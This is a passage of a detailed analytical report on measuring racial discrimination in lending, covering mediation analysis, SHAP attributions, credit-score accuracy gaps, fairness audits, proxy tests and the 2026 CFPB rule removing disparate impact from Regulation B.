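Rajamanickam's formulas are supposed to work even if unrecorded causes affect both finances and denial, as long as those causes are unrelated to race among applicants with the same $W$. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, contradicts this. Its requirements for interventional effects include having no unrecorded common causes of the mediator (here, finances) and the outcome (denial). The advantage of interventional effects is that they allow for a common cause that race affects, if it is recorded. Hejazi, van der Laan and colleagues (2020), who include both developers of the framework that Rajamanickam cites, also treat this common cause as part of the data in *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects*.

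An invented example shows that the guide is right. Suppose half the applicants in each group have parents who can help them with money. The records don't show this, but lenders find out, and they deny 10% of applicants with help and 50% of those without it, whatever their race or debt ratio. Among white applicants, 20% of those with help and 80% of those without it have a high debt ratio. Among Black applicants, the figures are 60% and 90%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the records look like this:

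| | High debt ratio | Low debt ratio | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 500, of whom 42% denied | 500, of whom 18% denied | 30% denied |
| Black applicants | 750, of whom 34% denied | 250, of whom 18% denied | 30% denied |

In this example, neither race nor the debt ratio affects anyone's chance of denial, so the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. But the formulas give a direct effect of −4 points and an indirect effect of +4. Among applicants with a high debt ratio, 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants lack help, so comparing people with the same debt ratio means comparing people in different circumstances. The example meets all of Rajamanickam's assumptions. His proof wrongly equates the denial rate among people who happen to have certain finances with the rate that would result if everyone were given those finances.

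The lower bound also fails. Rajamanickam argues that the interventional direct effect cannot exceed the natural one if worse finances never make anyone's denial less likely. Suppose lenders now ignore parental help for Black applicants with a high debt ratio, which raises the denial rate from 10% to 50% for those who have help. 10% of applicants have help and would have a high debt ratio if they were white, so the natural direct effect is 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. When debt ratios are drawn at random, 25% of applicants have both help and a high ratio, so the interventional direct effect is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points.

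*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which race affects the unrecorded cause. Proximal methods use recorded variables that carry information about an unrecorded one, and they need extra assumptions about how the recorded and unrecorded variables are related. The paper also notes that interventional direct and indirect effects do not sum to the total effect. Rajamanickam's estimates sum to the adjusted gap only because his two formulas always add up to it, as −4 and +4 add up to zero in the example.

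His estimates are still useful as a description. Black applicants had a denial rate about 2 points higher than white applicants with the same recorded finances in similar neighbourhoods, and differences in recorded finances accounted for the rest of the gap. Calling the 6.1 points "structural inequality" goes beyond description, because the records do not show why Black applicants had lower incomes or higher debt ratios, although there is plenty of historical evidence for a structural explanation.

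Even the description has weaknesses. The public records leave out credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the stated reasons for denial for denied applicants. If a lender cited an applicant's credit history when denying her, she gets a low inferred score, which is then used to help explain the same denial. Ordinary measurement error would also distort the results. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* calculates that in a linear model, measuring a mediator with a reliability of 0.80 makes the indirect effect about 20% too small, with the difference added to the direct effect. Rajamanickam's printed formula for correcting errors in his model of denials also has its signs reversed, so it would enlarge those errors.

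The split among the four features is even less certain. Income is part of the debt-to-income ratio, so an effect of race on income also changes the ratio. Zhou and Wodtke point out that when one mediator affects another, there is no unique way to divide the effect between them.

### The comparison with SHAP

Rajamanickam also trained a gradient-boosted model to predict denial from race, finances and neighbourhood. SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race, compared with his estimate of 1.9 for the direct effect. He says this is because SHAP attributes the indirect effect to the financial features. That explains why race does not get the 6.1 points, but not why 0.8 is less than 1.9, because the direct effect also holds finances fixed.

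Part of the difference may come from using another model, and part from averaging, which understates features that mainly affect predictions for a small group. Black applicants make up only 7.5% of the data. Even if a model added 1.9 points to each Black applicant's predicted risk, the average size of the interventional SHAP values for race would be less than 0.3 points. An analyst would recover the full 1.9 points by subtracting the average SHAP value for race among white applicants from the average among Black applicants.

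Rajamanickam is right that SHAP does not divide the financial features' attributions into credit risk and inherited disadvantage, but his own method does not either. It assigns all of the debt ratio's contribution to the indirect effect, whether or not the ratio affects repayment.

### Mortgage data with real credit scores

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses a confidential version of the same records for the whole country in 2018 and 2019. This version includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the programs that government-backed mortgage institutions use to judge applications. These systems may not use race or neighbourhood.

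Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were also more than 40 points lower on average. After the researchers adjusted for credit scores, debts, loan size, the automated recommendations and other recorded factors, the remaining gap in denial rates was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 percentage point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

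Bhutta and colleagues' figure of 2 points is close to Rajamanickam's 1.9, but they conclude that it overstates unequal treatment by lenders. Their first reason is that the automated recommendations also differ by race among applicants with the same recorded finances. Since the systems cannot use race, they must be using information the researchers lacked, such as applicants' cash reserves.

Their second reason comes from comparing lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants with similar finances. Strict lenders had larger unexplained racial gaps, while the least strict had gaps close to zero. We would expect this if minority applicants had weaker finances in ways the data don't record, because strict lenders would penalise those weaknesses more. Strict lenders could also have discriminated more, but the loans they made performed better than the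 recorded finances predicted, which suggests that they were screening for real risks.

So an unrecorded cause can push the estimated direct effect in either direction. Unrecorded parental help hid part of the direct effect in the invented example, while unrecorded cash reserves would inflate it. An unexplained gap is therefore not a safe lower bound on discrimination.

Bhutta and colleagues studied only whether lenders treat applicants differently when their risk factors are the same. They note that those risk factors partly reflect discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. They also found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service, which approval decisions would not show.

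### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers usually cannot rule out a hidden confounder, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a finding. This is called sensitivity analysis. Rajamanickam uses a measure known as the E-value. His direct effect raises the denial rate from 9.5% to about 11.4%, a ratio of 1.196, and the E-value is

$$1.196 + \sqrt{1.196 \times 0.196} \approx 1.68.$$

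A hidden cause could explain the whole direct effect if it were 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and made denial 1.68 times as likely. This threshold is called the E-value. If one of the two ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, if half of Black applicants but only a fifth of white applicants with the same recorded finances lacked cash reserves, the direct effect would disappear if lacking reserves made denial 1.75 times as likely. That does not seem far-fetched. Rajamanickam himself associates robustness with E-values well above 2. At the lower end of his confidence interval, where the effect is 0.1 points, the E-value is only about 1.11.

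His version of the test also covers only causes that differ by race among applicants in similar neighbourhoods. In the invented example, parental help was equally common in both groups, so the test would classify it as harmless even though it moved the estimate by 4 points.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applied sensitivity analysis to prediction models. A model is counterfactually fair if it would have made the same prediction for a person had they belonged to another group, with everything that membership would have changed about them changed too. One way to build such a model is to predict each feature from its causes, including group membership, and train the model only on the residuals, the parts of the features that these causes do not explain.

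Using residuals to make a fair prediction works if the causal graph is right. Suppose the protected group's savings are lower by one standard deviation, and group membership affects debts only through savings. The analyst predicts savings from group and debts from savings, and assumes that the two residuals are unrelated. But parents' wealth raises savings and lowers debts, which gives the residuals a correlation of −0.5. If the groups are equal in size and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst's estimate of how savings affect debts is off by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Changing a person's group then changes the analyst's debt residual by 0.4. If the model's prediction rises by half a point for each point of this residual, changing the person's group changes the "fair" prediction by 0.2.

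In this simple case, the analyst could notice the mistake because the average debt residuals would differ between the groups. Kilbertus and colleagues study correlations that cannot be detected from the data. They set a maximum correlation, search within that limit for the pattern of correlations that makes the model most unfair, and repeat the search with higher limits. A subject expert then has to judge which limit is plausible.

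They tried this on two datasets. One model predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores, and the other predicted the health of British health service staff from their job satisfaction. Confounding made both models less fair by the researchers' measure, but at every level of confounding tested, both were still fairer than ordinary models trained with or without race. The method takes the arrows in the graph as given, so it would not correct the error if an analyst left out an important one.

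### When a score is less informative for one group

A structural disadvantage can also affect how informative a lender's data are about people. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports on 50 million US consumers with data on their homes, incomes and likely race. They measured how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on other loans within two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the lowest quarter by income.

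The researchers considered two explanations for the score's lower accuracy for minority applicants. The formula might suit the majority better, or minority applicants' credit reports might contain less useful information. To test the first, they trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight in training reduced the accuracy gap much. But disadvantaged applicants had fewer past loans, shorter credit histories and more past defaults, and such differences explained about half of the gap.

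An attribution may not reveal this problem. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In each, half the people are reliable, with a 2% risk of default, and half are risky, with an 18% risk. A credit score, either good or bad, classifies 90% of the first group correctly but only 60% of the second. A lender that trains one model on everyone predicts a 6% risk of default for people with a good score and 14% for people with a bad one, and approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

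| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Attribution to a good score | −4 points | −4 points |
| Actual default rate with a good score | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Reliable people rejected | 10% | 40% |

Approval rates and attributions are the same in both groups, but the lender rejects reliable people in the second group four times as often as in the first. An auditor would need outcomes for each group to see this. If the lender knew the score was less accurate for the second group, it would predict an 8.4% default risk even for members with good scores and reject everyone in that group.

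Blattner and Nelson built an economic model to estimate the effects on real lending, assuming a lender who knows how accurate the score is for each group. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. In the model, making scores equally precise cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including normally distributed risk and noise, but its estimates of accuracy were similar to those from the direct comparison.

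This is evidence of a structural cause that a better algorithm would not remove. People who cannot get loans build up less credit history, so lenders find it harder to recognise them as reliable later. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis".

A smaller study also found a gap in approvals among people who would repay. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained models without protected characteristics on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. With logistic regression, a marginalised group that Alcarva defined by both ethnicity and social position still had an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Among applicants who repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

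A neural network was more accurate but had a lower ratio, 0.58. In the US credit bureau tests described earlier, by contrast, the larger models had the smaller gaps. Reweighting the training records barely helped in the US tests, but in Alcarva's study it raised the ratio to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy. So the effect of a more complex model, or of a particular remedy, may differ between lenders. The European results confirm that a gap can remain after protected characteristics are removed, but they do not show what caused it.

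### Defaults that lenders helped to cause, and defaults nobody saw

These accuracy comparisons all treat recorded defaults as the truth. Suppose lenders used to charge borrowers in one district more because most of them belonged to a protected group. At the higher price, 9% of the district's borrowers defaulted, but at a fair price 6% would have, the same as elsewhere. A new lender charges everyone the fair price and trains a model on these records, with postcode as a feature. If half of the records come from the district, the average prediction is 7.5% and SHAP attributes +1.5 points to living there.

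That attribution is correct, and the model fits its data perfectly. But it predicts a 9% risk for people whose risk with the new lender would be 6%. If the lender rejects anyone above 8%, it will make no loans in the district and so will get no new repayment data to correct the mistake.

The size of this label bias depends on how much more people paid. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that minority borrowers also pay more at lenders that use algorithms. But for mortgages in 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained interest rate differences of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. On a $200,000 loan that is $1 to $2 a month, which is unlikely to cause many defaults. A car dealer who charges 14% instead of 8% could have a much larger effect. To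 measure how interest rates affect defaults, researchers would need cases where rates changed for reasons unrelated to risk, because lenders also charge more to people they expect to default.

Some defaults also never reach the records. Blattner and Nelson point out that some lenders do not report to the main credit bureaus, and disadvantaged borrowers may use these lenders more often.

Lending records also don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which can cause selection bias. Suppose 1,000 people with little credit history apply for loans. A loan officer looks at their bank statements, which the lender doesn't keep, and approves the 200 who have always paid their rent on time. Of these, 4% default, while 15% of the other 800 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans will predict a 4% risk for anyone with little credit history, although the true average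 for the 1,000 applicants is 12.8%. SHAP would show that having little credit history lowers predicted risk if most other borrowers defaulted at rates above 4%.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the risk of rejected mortgage applicants in two ways. They followed the applicants' payments on credit cards, car loans and home equity loans, since more than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. They also used the timing of government exams that check whether banks serve their whole community. Just before an exam, banks lend more and approve some people they would normally reject. The researchers can then see whether those people repay. These methods help most with applicants who have other loans or are near the approval cutoff. The risk of people who have no credit history and are far below the cutoff remains largely unknown.

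### Controlling for the wrong variables

If researchers compare lending decisions without adjusting for relevant risks, they may find discrimination where there is none. Bhutta and colleagues note that a study without credit scores found denial gaps of 7 to 10 points, while they found gaps of 1 to 2 points. But adjusting for more variables can also hide discrimination, a problem that Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call included-variable bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

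The legal scholar Ian Ayres gives the example of the Duke Power Company, which required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job, and the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 1971. An analyst who compared Black workers only with white workers who had the same education would have missed much of the harm, because the diploma rule caused it.

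Suppose a lender approves every applicant who can show five years at the same address and rejects everyone else. In the comparison group 80% can show this, compared with 40% in the protected group, and meeting the rule has no connection with default. An analyst who adjusts for time at the address will find no gap in approval rates, but one who adjusts only for default risk will find a gap of 40 points.

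Rajamanickam's study adjusts for the income and minority share of each applicant's neighbourhood. If lenders avoided minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, Black and white applicants there would suffer equally, and neither his direct nor his indirect effect would include the harm. Bhutta and colleagues' study has a similar limitation because it adjusts for credit scores. That adjustment is reasonable when testing for unequal treatment, but the result cannot show whether a lender's minimum score is stricter than necessary. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that strict standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk.

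Jung and colleagues propose estimating each person's risk from all the available data, including race, comparing decisions for people with the same estimated risk, and then testing how much a hidden confounder could change the result. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops in New York, where the decision was whether to frisk someone for a weapon. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Adjusting for everything the police recorded reduced the ratio to 1.2, but adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave a substantially larger disparity.

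Their method can show whether a lender's decisions follow risk, but only if the measure of risk is trustworthy. In the district where borrowers once paid too much, the method would use the 9% default rate as the measure of risk, and the rejections would appear justified. It also does not explain why risk differs between groups.

Some researchers instead compare how often approved borrowers in each group repay, reasoning that a lender with a double standard will approve only the safest members of the disfavoured group. Jung and colleagues show how this comparison can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the lender approves everyone above 90%. Approved Black borrowers will repay more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

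### Whether race can be a cause

Mediation studies of race face a more basic objection. The natural direct effect refers to the finances a Black applicant would have had if she were white. But her parents, neighbourhood, schooling and family wealth might also have been different, and it is not clear that the person we are imagining is still her.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in a 2018 law review article that this way of thinking is wrong about what race is, because it treats race as a trait that could be switched while everything else about a person stayed the same. In her view, being Black in the United States partly *consists of* being in certain social relations, including unequal ones in housing and work. The philosopher Lily Hu has made similar arguments about causal graphs. If segregated housing is part of what makes race the social category it is, an arrow from race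 to neighbourhood misdescribes the connection, and "the effect of race with neighbourhood held fixed" may have no clear meaning.

One reply is to study the lender's perception by changing the race that a lender sees on an application without changing the applicant, as in the experiments that swapped names in language model prompts. This gives unequal treatment by a lender a clear meaning. Critics can answer that a name or a college also carries social meaning, so changing it does not isolate race. The experiments also do not show how applicants came to have different finances.

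Jung and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to define the causal effect of race rigorously, and instead measure disparities between people of similar risk. A group can suffer an unjustified disadvantage even if no one can say what its members would have been like in another group.

Researchers can also ask what would happen if something other than race changed. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* recommends this for work on social disparities, where the useful comparison is often with a world in which a particular disadvantage has been removed. Rajamanickam's indirect effect then estimates how far Black applicants' denial rate would fall if their finances matched those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. This avoids imagining a person with a different race, but it still assumes that changing applicants' finances would change lenders' decisions as the records suggest,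 which is false in the example with parental help.

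## Fairness audits of lenders and the law behind them

A lender has to decide whether to use a model even when it is unclear why two groups have different denial rates. US fair lending law has led many lenders to set up formal procedures for that decision. In *The Fair Lending Model*, researchers from the nonprofit Upturn and other institutions interviewed 35 people who carry out or oversee these procedures, including engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Government examinations of lenders are confidential, so outsiders rarely get such a detailed account. The sample did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the CFPB changed its main discrimination rule in 2026.

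### The steps of an audit

Lenders first decide how closely to examine each model. Models that approve loans or set prices usually get the fullest review.

To compare groups, a lender needs to know which applicants belong to each. Mortgage applicants may state their race. Lenders offering other kinds of credit can generally collect this information only to test themselves for discrimination, and most estimate it instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are 40 × 3 to 60, or 2 to 1, so BISG gives a probability of 67%. Lenders have no comparable method for most other protected characteristics, such as disability. One engineer reported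 that testing mostly covered race and sex.

The lender then measures gaps between groups, using the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference. These measures can show that a model approves members of one group less often, whatever the reason. Interviewees complained that regulators had never told them which measure to use or how large a gap was too large.

One lawyer's institution instead compares the gap in predicted default rates with the gap in past default rates, and treats a model as low risk if it does not widen the gap. The earlier lender that approved people only on savings would pass this test, even though its adverse impact ratio is 0.61 and savings have no effect on default. Its model predicts default rates of 11.4% for the comparison group and 13.6% for the protected group, a gap of 2.2 percentage points, while the actual rates are 9.5% and 15.5%, a gap of 6 points.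 The test also makes no adjustment for any past defaults that unfair interest rates helped to cause.

Lenders also review individual features, asking whether each has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of features, and most reviewers would presumably put savings on the green list. Attributions can show how much the model relies on a feature and how much of the gap in predictions comes through it. They do not help reviewers decide whether the feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, which reviewers judge from their own beliefs about borrowers.

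If the gap is large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees reported that their firms mainly drop one feature at a time and retrain, a method that did badly in the credit bureau tests. A few firms train thousands of models with different features and settings, then pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

| Step | What it can establish | Role of attributions |
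|---|---|---|
| Estimate group membership | Roughly who belongs to each group | None |
| Measure gaps | Whether outcomes differ, and by how much | None |
| Review features | Which features the model relies on, and which carry information about group | Measure reliance and divide up the predicted gap |
| Search for alternatives | Whether a similar model has a smaller gap | Can suggest features to change, but a search can do without them |
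| Choose reasons for rejection letters | Which features counted against an applicant | Can supply the reasons |

### What happens to the results

A fair lending team usually cannot stop a model. Interviewees said the team advises business executives, who may decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk.

Much of the argument is about how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. Some firms accepted no loss. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to make it fairer.

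Lenders also worry that using race to make a model fairer could count as disparate treatment, so many keep data on race away from their modellers. One engineer said that modellers could not see the results of the disparate impact analysis, so they "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. Another institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could learn a lot about the hidden data.

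Some firms audit much more thoroughly than others. One engineer's firm searched a large range of models until it could show that it "could not have done any better". A lawyer at another firm saw little value in statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the firm would not know what to change. Others described writing memos to justify a disparity to regulators. Such a memo might argue that Black applicants have lower credit scores because they have defaulted more often. That may accurately describe past loans, but it does not explain why they defaulted more often.

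### Three cases

The best-documented outside audit of a lending model is that of Upstart, an online lending marketplace that has used information about applicants' education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart had offered a hypothetical Howard University graduate a more expensive loan than an otherwise similar New York University graduate. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model as an independent monitor.

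The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It compared outcomes between groups, tested for proxies and searched for alternative models. It found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, and that alternatives with smaller gaps existed. But the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how close an alternative's performance must be to the original's. The monitor favoured accounting for statistical uncertainty in the performance measures, and Upstart did not accept this as a reason to adopt a model that appeared less accurate. More detailed explanations of the original model would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about how much performance a lender must give up to narrow the gaps.

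In January 2025, the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders that used advanced credit scoring models, some with more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic credit card applicants. They also used open-source software for reducing bias and found possible alternative models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. They directed the lenders to search for alternatives themselves and to check that their methods for choosing the reasons in rejection letters worked.

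In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest had also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and some of its rejection letters allegedly gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement did not establish that these allegations were true.

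A college's default rate is a feature with hidden causes. Graduates of one college may default more often because their families have less money to help them, because employers pay them less, or because the college taught them badly. An attribution could show how much the rate counted against an applicant, but it would be the same whatever the cause. The attorney general could challenge the use of the rate without determining the cause.

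### A test for proxies

Regulators have also not told lenders how closely a feature must be linked to a protected group before it counts as a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for this. Sharma, its only author, works for Upstart, which funded the research. Upstart has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

The test measures a feature's "proxy capacity" by its most revealing value or range of values. If $Z = 1$ means that someone belongs to the group and $R$ is a range of the feature $X$, the test flags the feature when

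$$\max_R P(Z = 1 \mid X \in R) \ge T.$$

A single threshold for every group would be too lenient for small groups. If a group makes up half of all applicants, a range in which 95% of people are members has shifted the odds of membership from 1:1 to 19:1. If the group makes up only 3%, reaching 95% would mean multiplying the odds by about 614. Sharma therefore fixes the factor $B$ by which the odds must rise. For a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of applicants, the threshold is

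$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, this gives 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

Checking the range of a feature's values where a group's share is highest can uncover links that ordinary correlation misses. Sharma simulated a group that made up 20% of the population. When membership rose steadily with a feature, the correlation was 0.62, and members made up 89% of people in the tenth of values where their share was highest. When members were concentrated in a small part of the feature's range, the correlation fell to 0.02, but the highest share was still 86%. The test would flag both features, because both shares exceed the 83% threshold for $B = 19$.

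In the Adult census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. Most reviewers would have caught those, so the result for country of birth was more useful. On a common measure of average association, being born in the United States was more strongly associated with whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam. The test flagged the three Asian countries instead.

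The choice of $B$ can decide whether a feature is flagged as a proxy. In census data from California, Sharma found that at least 29% of people without a high school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with about 12% of the whole sample. This was just enough to flag education as a proxy with $B = 3$, but with $B = 19$ the threshold would have been 72%. Sharma leaves the choice of $B$ to each lender, and notes that lenders and regulators have accepted credit scores even though they differ between groups.

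When lenders estimate race with BISG, the test is also less reliable for postcodes, because errors in the estimates are linked to where people live.

#### What a test of one feature misses

Sharma acknowledges that several features together can reveal group membership even if each one passes the test. Suppose half of all applicants belong to the protected group, and five features each double the odds of membership. Each one alone raises the probability from 50% to 67%, well below the 95% threshold. If the features are independent within each group, an applicant with all five has odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. A model that uses all five could therefore identify the group even if the lender approved each feature separately.

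The paper's proposed remedy has a related weakness, since a sufficiently flexible model could undo it. Instead of removing a flagged feature, the lender adds a correction to it, which an algorithm calculates from the applicant's other features. In the California data, removing education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. With different strengths of correction, one version of the method kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had added. The corrected feature no longer revealed race by itself. But the model also receives the other features, so its full set of inputs contains as much information about race as before, and it could learn the correction and subtract it.

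A feature can also produce a large gap without being a proxy under this test. In the savings example, 62% of low savers belong to the protected group, so low savings raise the odds that an applicant belongs to that group by a factor of only about 1.6. But the entire approval gap comes through savings, because they are the only feature in the model.

Savings would also pass a test based on a Federal Reserve definition that Sharma considers insufficient for identifying proxies. Under that definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it is associated with the group. Savings predict default even among people of the same group, since low savers default 8 percentage points more often than ample savers in both groups (14.5% against 6.5% in the comparison group, and 18.5% against 10.5% in the protected group). But they do so because of neighbourhood, which the lender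 has not recorded.

### The reasons a US lender must give

The rules on rejection letters are stricter about accuracy than about explanation. The CFPB's official commentary limits the reasons to factors that the lender scored and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. A lender that relies on an outside credit score must give the specific reasons for its own decision, such as overdue debts, not just the main factors behind that score.

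The letter may list "length of residence" without specifying that the applicant had lived there too briefly. This makes it easier to use attributions, which often cannot show whether a higher value would raise or lower the prediction, but it makes the letter less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on how these duties apply to decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with a later circular on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons is still in force. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) lists the rules on rejection letters among the parts of the regulation that the 2026 changes left alone.

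### The removal of disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in all lending. Regulation B, which the CFPB administers, implements the Act. From 1977 until 2026, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for decisions about creditworthiness. Under this test, a lender could defend a practice that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well.

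The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, neutral criteria are now illegal only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or used them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that characteristic.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency reasons that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's summary (2026). It also points out that the Supreme Court has not found disparate impact claims available under every discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The law firm expects that the change could reduce banks'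 compliance costs and risk of being sued. The rule also follows an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to stop using disparate impact. Supporters could add that lenders never had a clear standard to follow, as the interviews confirm.

Opponents reply that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted an effects test. NCLC points out that reports from both houses of Congress supported applying that test to credit, federal agencies jointly endorsed it in 1994, and Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting it. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argued in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the CFPB could not give a concrete example of the harm it wanted to prevent, and that disparate impact analysis had led lenders to adopt fairer practices. According to Husch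 Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB adopted its proposal even though most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

Both sides can cite the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The history and purpose of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act favour the CFPB's opponents. The CFPB's strongest argument is the Act's text, because "on the basis of" refers to consequences less clearly than the wording of some other laws.

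Courts do not have to accept the agency's reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will. In the meantime, the commentary protects lenders that follow it in good faith from civil liability under the Act.

The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first suit against the rule in May 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB did not properly analyse the rule's costs or answer public comments, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer reports. Both suits also challenge the parts of the rule that make it harder to prove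 that a lender discouraged people from applying and that restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

In the US, disparate impact law still applies to mortgages and other home-related loans under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants may be able to use state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, and opponents have challenged them.

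### Evidence of effects and evidence of intent

The choice of legal test matters in the savings example. Under an effects test, a regulator could start from the approval rates of 62% and 38%. The lender would have to show a business need for its cutoff, and the regulator could look for another model that met this need with a smaller gap. Neither side would have to show why low savers default more often. If no such model existed, the lender would probably win even though savings have no effect on default, so an effects test can leave structural bias in place.

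Under the CFPB's new comment, the gap alone would not be enough. Someone challenging the lender would have to show that savings worked as a proxy and that the lender designed or applied the criterion intending to treat groups differently. Savings would not count as a proxy under either test described above, so the challenge would probably fail at the first step.

A postcode is a more likely target. SHAP could show that a model relied on it, and Sharma's test could show that some postcodes reveal race, but neither would show why the lender included it. Perhaps an algorithm tried hundreds of features and kept those that improved its predictions, and nobody thought about race. Emails, records of feature reviews and a history of rejected alternatives would be better evidence of intent. They might show, for example, that a lender kept a postcode after its own reviewers put it on the red list.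 Even this would not be conclusive, because a lender can know that a feature harms a group and keep it only for profit.

The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* still treats disparate treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". It also prohibits discrimination based on the race of people who live near a property offered as collateral. A mortgage lender that lowered scores because of a neighbourhood's racial composition could therefore break the rule even if it meant no harm. It is less clear how courts will apply this to a postcode, which is neutral on its face. A lender could also cite in its defence the commentary's remark that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment".

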